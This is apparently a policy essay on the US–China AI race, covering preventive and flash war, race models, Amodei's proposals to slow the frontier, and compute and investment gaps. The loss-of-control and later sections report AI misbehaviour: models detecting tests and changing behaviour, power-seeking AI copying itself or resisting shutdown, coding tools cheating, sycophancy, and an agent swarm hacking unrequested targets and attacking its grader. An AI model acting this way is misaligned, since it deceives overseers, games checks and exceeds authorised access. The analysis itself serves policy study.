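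States have sometimes attacked a rival before it could become too strong, which scholars call preventive war. Rendall and colleagues think such a war over AI is unlikely. Political leaders have never dealt with superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Sabotage might fail, as critics of MAIM argue, and openly attacking a nuclear-armed rival would be a huge risk when its AI looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues still think a government might take that risk, as Kennedy's did over Cuba, if it could clearly see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they add that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

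Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the same volume, is more worried about an early attack. The superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up military talks, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought its deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike immediately. But this speed could also prevent a war, because a government would have so little time to detect a rival's breakthrough, agree on what it meant and prepare an attack, and the rival would be trying to keep it secret.

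Brundage also describes a "flash war", which could start without anyone deciding to attack. Automated systems on each side would respond to one another and do serious damage before any leader understood what was happening. He compares it to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Hotlines would probably be too slow unless governments had prepared for such a war in advance, and he found no public evidence that they had done much. This seems a more plausible danger than preventive war, because it would take only ordinary military automation and a mistake.

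### Losing control of AI

An AI system could escape human control without anyone intending harm. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they like, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Developers also see what a system does in training without knowing why, so a system that behaves well there may behave very differently elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

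More power and resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal, and a shutdown would usually stop it from achieving anything. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals might therefore copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. It could also harm people without hating them, by using resources they need.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes this more likely because developers can build AGI faster if they ignore safety. The least careful developers may finish first, and fear of that pushes careful ones to cut corners too. Competitors also keep secrets, which makes it harder for them to cooperate on safety and for the public to judge the risks.

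In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain part of the problem with a simple model from the writer Joe Carlsmith. It compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Safety research raises the first level, and ordinary AI research raises the second. Tests can show the developer that its AI is about to pass the safe level, but this is of little use unless the developer is in a position to stop.

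Racing also leaves less time for safety research at each level of AI capability. If a model would normally be the most advanced for 12 months and racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have six months to learn from it before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that researchers need advanced models to study, and that those models can do much of the safety work themselves. In this example, that argument holds only if AI more than doubles the pace of safety research. That might happen, but competition gives companies a reason to use their best models to build better ones rather than to do safety research.

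Rendall and colleagues don't claim that disaster is certain. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a survey from the same year, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such a system could fail to get power, so the survey doesn't measure the chance of catastrophe. Fearon asks how anyone can define something that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This reply shows that the danger is possible, but not how likely it is.

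### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how competition erodes safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

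Two other numbers, µ and e, affect what the teams choose. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. Enmity, or e, measures how much the teams mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(e × n). If that formula gives more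 than 1, they choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n).

With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and it rises to 80 percent. A team pays for its own recklessness only if it wins, and with five teams it wins less often. The results also depend on what the teams know:

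| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

If two teams know only their own capabilities, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, so even the most capable team possible chooses only 0.5. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. If it took more care, the second team could cut its own precautions, overtake the leader and still have some chance of success. A leader with a lead of 0.8 therefore runs a 20 percent risk of disaster, while one with a lead of 0.1 runs a 90 percent risk.

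Jeffrey Ding cited this model for its findings about the number of competitors. But the version in which capabilities are public also covers the size of the gap between competitors, and it supports Anthropic's claim that a comfortable lead makes the leader safer.

Adding competitors does not always increase the risk. If µ is 10 and teams know only their own capabilities, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

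Reducing enmity either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 and no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, the risk in the first example drops from 50 percent to zero for two teams, and from 80 to 60 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that countries could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

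The percentages are illustrations, since nobody knows the real values of µ and e, and the model doesn't include governments watching each other and responding over several years. The finding about information also complicates the case for restraint, because two countries can't check an agreement without learning about each other's progress, and in the model that knowledge makes them less careful. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy would make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

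### Cutting corners and dropping rules

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage argues that AI companies already cut corners. He accepts that they may have shortened their tests partly because they had become better at testing, but thinks that if that were the only reason, they would have fixed more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools reportedly cheated on coding problems. These examples show that competition encourages haste, but not how much of it comes from fear of China.

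Governments can also cut corners by dropping safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month gained does more for national security than oversight would. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the lead it produces lasts, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and being first adds more security than dropping the rules takes away.

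A lead in AI may not last. On one public leaderboard, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Such a short lead would be a weak reason to give up safety rules, unless a country could do something decisive with it in a few months.

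Abiri also thinks that good rules need not slow companies much. When Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, it cut the average approval time by 40 percent. This is some evidence for his view, but firms that choose to take part in such a scheme may differ from other firms, and most of his evidence comes from industries other than AI, such as finance, cars and medicines. He acknowledges that badly designed rules can be costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His argument that Chinese developers also face rules is more convincing. China requires security assessments for public chatbots, and one such assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months.

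Abiri's main claim is that dropping rules makes a country less secure at home. Cheap AI lets foreign agents fake an official's voice or face. Governments can make this harder by requiring labels that show where an image came from, making online platforms disclose how they choose what to show people, and holding companies liable for foreseeable harm. Without such rules, companies have little reason to pay for these protections, and the public becomes easier to deceive. He also expects that over the next few years AI will help small groups make biological weapons. Protection depends partly on rules for testing models and screening synthetic DNA orders.

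The biological danger is a better argument than Abiri's examples of deception, which are less alarming, because a single biological failure could be catastrophic. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon made share prices fall only briefly. A government could also accept everything Abiri says about rules and still race, as long as it kept the rules in place.

### If China races anyway

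If the United States holds back and China doesn't, the less careful country might reach superintelligence first. Americans would then face Chinese domination as well as most of the dangers of a race. Rendall and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, which they call the "unilateralist's curse". When several groups can each act alone, the least cautious one may decide what happens to everyone. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

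*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such certainty is unrealistic, because each country's choice affects the other's. If Americans race, Chinese leaders are more likely to believe that they must race too. If Americans hold back, they can still offer China an agreement or threaten sanctions or perhaps sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that enforcement would have to be very strong and that few concrete proposals for it exist. Their reply shows that a government should try other options before racing, but it gives little guidance to a government that has tried them and failed.

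Such a government would have to compare two bad outcomes. Suppose racing lowers the chance of Chinese domination by 30 percentage points and raises the chance of a global catastrophe by 10. Racing then makes sense only if the catastrophe would be less than three times as bad as Chinese domination. A government that thought the two equally bad, like the teams with an enmity of 1, would race. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction could be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage.

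Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States use part of a lead over China in AI to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm it without unacceptable losses. They add that an American government with a monopoly on superintelligence might not care about safety, and that an American leader might use the monopoly to become a dictator. Their objection that the plan assumes China would not start a preventive war in the meantime is weaker, because by their own account such a war is unlikely.

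Brundage wants restraint to be mutual. He proposes common standards for human oversight, protection against theft, and keeping AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Countries that complied could buy advanced chips, and those that refused could lose access. He thinks agreement is possible because neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI. His plan depends on inspectors being able to detect cheating, and whether they could is a separate dispute.

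Rendall and colleagues put more hope in safety research than in a ban, because they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A country can do this research without waiting for an agreement, and it has a reason to share the results even with a rival. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is helpful but imperfect because, unlike a lock, which does not make a missile more powerful, a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to an army.

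## The case for slowing down while keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this position in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and then make perhaps a decade of progress in a year or less, leaving developers the least time to check their work when mistakes were most dangerous. He argued that the United States would have no margin for safety if China were only two months behind, but that with a two-year lead it could "cash in" part of that lead by pausing to work on safety, and still come first. He therefore wanted the country to build a lead quickly, and above all to stop Chinese spies from stealing its AI companies' secrets.

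Aschenbrenner agrees with supporters of matching that the United States must not come second, and with supporters of restraint that a race at full speed could end in catastrophe. He therefore wants the country to build a lead large enough that it can slow down and still stay ahead.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei turned this idea into a programme in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had 172 million views by the time Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

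Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that since about that summer AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He thought that, left unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

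He still thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter made little sense, because nobody knew what to do with the time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about these dangers. Current models have these abilities, so researchers can learn from them. If slowing down gave researchers even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels, and they used it well, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk.

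Amodei proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take in strict order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, presumably because competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so governments would have to help.
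- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, and Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He therefore asked the American government for much the same controls on chips, smuggling and foreign data centres as Anthropic had recommended in May. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants technological hegemony.

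On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing of the frontier, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic itself adopted one of only 14 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). That wait could lengthen over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, 2026). Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

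A week later Amodei said that American companies should not pause unless China did too. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a global freeze that countries could verify. But he put the chance of China joining at "very low" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He thought it more realistic for export controls and better security to hold China back, and for Chinese leaders to slow their own developers because AI also threatens the Communist Party.

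### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the United States leads by L months, meaning that China needs L months at its present pace to match today's best American models. If American developers stop completely, China catches up after L months at that pace, or after L/r months if it speeds up to r times that pace. If it can also copy published American results that would otherwise have taken it G months to find at its present pace, it catches up after (L − G)/r months.

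The table shows how long an American pause could last before China caught up, taking r as 1.5 where China speeds up and G as 2 where it copies:

| American lead | China keeps its pace | China speeds up by half | China copies two months' worth of results | China does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | 10 months | 6.7 months |
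| 24 months | 24 months | 16 months | 22 months | 14.7 months |

Copying shortens a six-month lead by a third but a 24-month lead by only a twelfth. It also helps China catch up more than move ahead, because once China draws level with a United States that has paused AI development, it has nothing left to copy.

A slowdown can last longer than a full pause, but it gains no more time for safety work. If the United States leads by L months and its developers work at half speed while China keeps its pace, the lead lasts 2L months. In that time the Americans make the progress they would normally make in L months, so they gain L months, the same as in a full pause. To gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, the United States would therefore need a lead of 12 to 24 months and would have to use up all of it, but Wildeford and Delaney estimate the lead at about six months.

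Chip controls could lengthen the pause that a lead allows, which is the best reason for pairing them with a slowdown. If controls cut China's pace by half, a six-month lead would allow a 12-month pause. If both countries moved at half speed, the lead would not shrink. The time available therefore depends at least as much on how much China slows down as on the size of the U.S. lead. New controls would take time to slow China, though, because they do not take away the chips its developers already have. A pause that began before the controls slowed China would use up the lead at the full rate.

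These calculations assume steady progress, and Amodei is worried about progress that speeds up. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, says that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Such a slowdown would only limit the acceleration. If China were not accelerating, the United States might lose none of its lead. But if Chinese developers also had AI that tripled the speed of their research, a full US pause would erase a six-month lead in two months.

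### The reaction in America

Heads of competing companies sided with Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to give independent evaluators the same access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably too.

President Trump was less receptive. He announced AI Force and posted many times on Truth Social that week about winning in AI. But his administration did not reject everything the executives asked for. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to embedded evaluators.

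Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instincts were right. The charge in his title would be fair if American companies paused for longer than their lead, but Amodei rules that out. The charge is weak against what Anthropic has done, because its 14-day waits add up to six weeks at most over three successive models. They probably set it back by less, since people and older models keep working in the meantime. The charge is stronger against the proposed law, because three waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between six and nine months, which could be more than the whole American lead unless China slowed down as well.

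Other critics thought Amodei too hostile to China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Leavy objects to the slowdown and Shultz to the hawkishness, but Amodei's plan depends on both. Chip controls would allow a longer pause, but if the United States didn't pause, they would simply be a way to outpace China.

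In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, is more concerned with who decides. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public, with talk of a potential $30 trillion market. A company in first place has less to lose than its competitors if everyone slows down together, and Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

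Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot do. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. The objection about penalties is the stronger of the two, and Amodei partly meets it in his second essay by asking for a law. Anthropic's own measures do put it at a disadvantage, since delaying a new model gives competitors time. But investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, though a few hours of trading are weak evidence of the long-term effect.

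### What safety rules would cost

Most of the safety rules that legislators have proposed are much milder than a pause. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how these rules would affect the American lead. He started from an estimate that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years.

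The bills Alexander considered, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would mainly require the largest AI companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government if the models could. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, were already running similar tests, on budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for testing at a company such as OpenAI, and expected its next big model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would matter more, and suggested a total added cost of 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for possible later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

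If training were 2 percent more expensive, American developers who could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander does not convert this into time, but it can be calculated from his figures. If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth 12 to 24 months, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, the rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days.

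Selling chips to China would shrink the American lead far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites calculations by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that allowing sales of advanced chips would cut the American advantage in compute from 10–30 times to about two times. By the same conversion, a lead of one to two years would shrink to between four and seven months. The chipmaker Nvidia has lobbied hard for permission to make such sales. Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, warn about losing to China while supporting chip exports that would help China far more than those rules would.

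His estimate of a one- to two-year lead assumes that a model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it. The lead is probably shorter, because Chinese models have stayed closer than this assumption implies. A shorter lead hardly affects his conclusion about the rules, since making training 2 percent more expensive would take less than two days off a six-month lead. His assumption that the rules will stay cheap matters more. He concedes that ten rules that each added 10 percent to the cost of training could decide a close race, and by the same conversion they would shorten a lead by five to ten months.

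Alexander also thinks some rules could increase the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their models from theft, and the precautions that keep a rogue AI from escaping also make it harder for Chinese spies to break in. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Modest rules now might also prevent much harsher ones after an accident.

He makes a strong case that testing and disclosure cost almost nothing. But his percentages measure the cost of training, whereas Amodei's speed limit directly delays companies, which can't shorten a 90-day wait by buying more chips.

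### Is there any time to spend?

The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, argues that Amodei's own reasoning explains why slowing down is nearly impossible. If a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as he thinks, a government has good reason to keep every month of its lead.

The United States cannot be sure how large its lead is. If American officials believe they lead by six months but the real lead is three, a six-month pause would leave the country three months behind. A government prone to overestimating its rival, as American officials overestimated the Soviet Union during the missile gap, would keep concluding that its lead was too small to slow down. If it underestimated China instead, it might not notice until China had moved ahead.

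It is also not obvious when to pause. Both Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the extra time when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous and for researchers to learn something useful from it. But AI is also likely to be improving fastest then, so each month of lead will matter more and leaders will be most reluctant to give it up. If they pause earlier, they may have no lead left when the more dangerous models arrive, unless their country can pull ahead again.

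The United States holds the lead as a country, but individual companies decide when to train models. A company that pauses alone may lose its place to an American competitor within weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, at second hand, an Anthropic statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation Anthropic wants. American companies therefore have to slow down together before the country can use any of its lead. Congress could require that without China's consent, which makes slowing down while keeping a lead easier to put into practice than mutual restraint.

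The United States seems to have some time to spare. Better testing takes days, and a lead of several months could absorb a few two-week delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also supports the three bills Amodei backs for restraining China (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). But he considers even the best safety practices Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate", and if he is right, a few weeks will not be enough.

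A pause of a year or two is only possible if China slows down too, by choice or because it runs short of chips. If China kept going, an American pause might end with China caught up and the safety problems unsolved. The United States would then have to choose between racing again without a lead and staying stopped while China went ahead. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but also that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first.

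## How large the gap is and what spending says about it

How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead, which varies greatly by measure. American AI companies raised about 23 times as much private money in 2025 as Chinese ones, and the United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI computing capacity as China. But the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

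### What each country spends

Most of the figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The figure for the Pentagon's AI budget request comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Under $1 billion |
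| AI companies newly funded in 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 33 or fewer |
| State funding | $20.4 billion (contracts and grants, 2013–2024) | $184 billion (guidance funds, 2000–2023) | No comparable figure |
| Military AI | $1.8 billion (request for 2024) | No published budget | No published budget |

Private investment here means financing rounds, such as venture capital, for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. It leaves out what established companies spend from their own revenue. Stanford HAI puts Google's capital spending in 2025 at more than $150 billion, about twelve times all private AI investment in China, though Google did not spend all of it on AI. A few huge deals also strongly affect the totals. OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than three times China's total for the year.

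The main omission on the Chinese side is public money. By one estimate, guidance funds, which the Chinese state sets up to earn a return while serving its priorities, invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI counts only $20.4 billion in American government contracts and grants for AI over a shorter period. Adding these sums to private investment since 2013 gives about $778 billion for the United States and $316 billion for China, which reduces the American advantage from 23 times to two and a half times.

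That calculation is crude because it mixes different periods, may count some money twice where a guidance fund joined a private funding round, and leaves out a $138 billion state fund for AI and other technologies that China announced in March 2025. But the ratio of 23 to 1 is misleading too, because it covers a single year in which American private investment grew by 160 percent.

Even an accurate spending total would be hard to interpret, because the same money buys different things in the two countries. Chinese engineers generally cost less, but a Chinese company may be unable to buy the chips it wants at any price.

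The military figures are the least reliable. Neither China nor Russia publishes an AI budget for its armed forces, and the American figure depends on what counts as AI. The $5 billion that Scharre used for 2020 was an outside estimate of AI-related research and development. The Pentagon requested only about $800 million for AI for 2021, so the two counts must have covered different projects. The budget may also list some AI purchases as ordinary software. According to Transformer, the data company Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion during these years.

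Without reliable figures, officials have trouble checking bold claims, as they did during the bomber and missile gaps. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Only the figures for state funding suggest that China spends more. Wang's company was selling AI to the Pentagon and won a $249 million deal in 2022.

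### Why Russia dropped out

Russia is not among the fifteen countries with the most private AI investment in 2025, a list that ends with Sweden at $970 million. It is also missing from the list of countries with the most newly funded AI companies, where Spain is last with 33 companies. Unless the database behind these lists misses most Russian deals, Russia has too little private capital in AI to pay for frontier models.

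Russia seems to be short of AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. All other countries, including Russia, share the remaining 18 percent.

The figures therefore support leaving Russia out of comparisons of frontier AI. They are much weaker evidence about its armed forces or its hackers, who can use models developed in other countries. Chinese companies publish some of their best models for anyone to download, so a Russian hacking group does not have to be further behind the frontier than the best of those models.

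### Compute

Large data centres are harder to hide than spending. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. AI chips give off so much heat that analysts can estimate a building's computing power from the cooling equipment on and around it. Cottier and Bye left out one zone of the campus, where the buildings had few cooling towers. In the other two zones, they found four buildings that could supply 286 megawatts to their computers.

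They then estimated which chips were inside from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. Three of the buildings were running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so together they would have roughly three-fifths of the capacity of Colossus 2.

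Huawei's Horinger site is formidable by an absolute standard. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, its best model in 2023. Horinger could train several such models at once. A government concerned about China reaching some fixed level of capability would have had to start worrying years ago, while one concerned with how the two countries compare can take some reassurance from Colossus 2.

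Estimates of the two countries' total AI compute are fairly consistent. Bogaart and colleagues' shares imply that the United States has about seven times as much as China. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives the same figure in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine times. Bogaart and colleagues also report that newly added capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. If the American total has grown at about that rate, China now has about as much compute as the United States had 25 months ago, because a sevenfold difference is 2.8 doublings.

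The Chinese figures in these comparisons are much less certain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of Chinese data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. It counted more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. This gap is much smaller than sevenfold because the count covers the power available to data centres of every kind. China therefore seems to be short of advanced chips more than of buildings or electricity.

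Lists of the largest data centres are a poor measure of a country's total compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) places three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres in China, but those 60 contain only about 27 percent of the world's AI compute. The location of chips is also misleading, because Chinese developers can rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses compute without rules like those that require banks to identify their customers.

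### Models and hacking

With a lag of about two years in compute, Chinese developers might be expected to have models about two years behind. They are far closer than that. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day on which developers released each major open-weight model and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a combined index of tests. The difference is the model's lag:

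| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, so correct figures quoted a month apart can differ by nearly 50 percent.

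The gap between open and closed models only approximates the gap between China and the United States. Two of the models in the table are American, and the newer of them is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Chinese developers can also have models whose weights they have not yet published. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and published the weights in November. When first released, the model was only one to two months behind the American model it equalled.

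But American companies hold models back too, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached these scores earlier in private. This may partly explain why Dan Wang puts American developers six to nine months ahead. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests, which would make a follower look closer than it is.

Stanford HAI's latest report puts the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In May 2023 the American lead was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test. Most of the catching up happened early. Abiri put the gap at 1.7 percent in February 2025, so if the two leaderboards are comparable, China has not narrowed the gap since then. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*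 (2025) had predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025. China came close, but the remaining gap has been harder to close.

China is further behind in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since narrowed the gap slightly, to about five months. AISI tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones, and it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

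A model that is six months behind can still do serious damage. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack the unfixed versions. How much a lag of a few months matters for national security is a separate dispute.

### Who uses AI

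Adoption is the weakest area for the United States, despite its investment and invention in AI. Stanford HAI estimates that 28.3 percent of Americans use generative AI, which ranks the country 24th in the world, far behind Singapore at 61 percent and the United Arab Emirates at 54 percent.

That does not put China ahead. In Stanford HAI's survey of organisations, AI use grew fastest in China and Europe in 2025, but Ding's evidence on cloud computing suggests that China's growth started from a low level. China's clearest lead is in factories, where it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Many industrial robots use little AI, so this is better evidence of where China could use advanced AI than of how much it uses now.

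### What export controls have done

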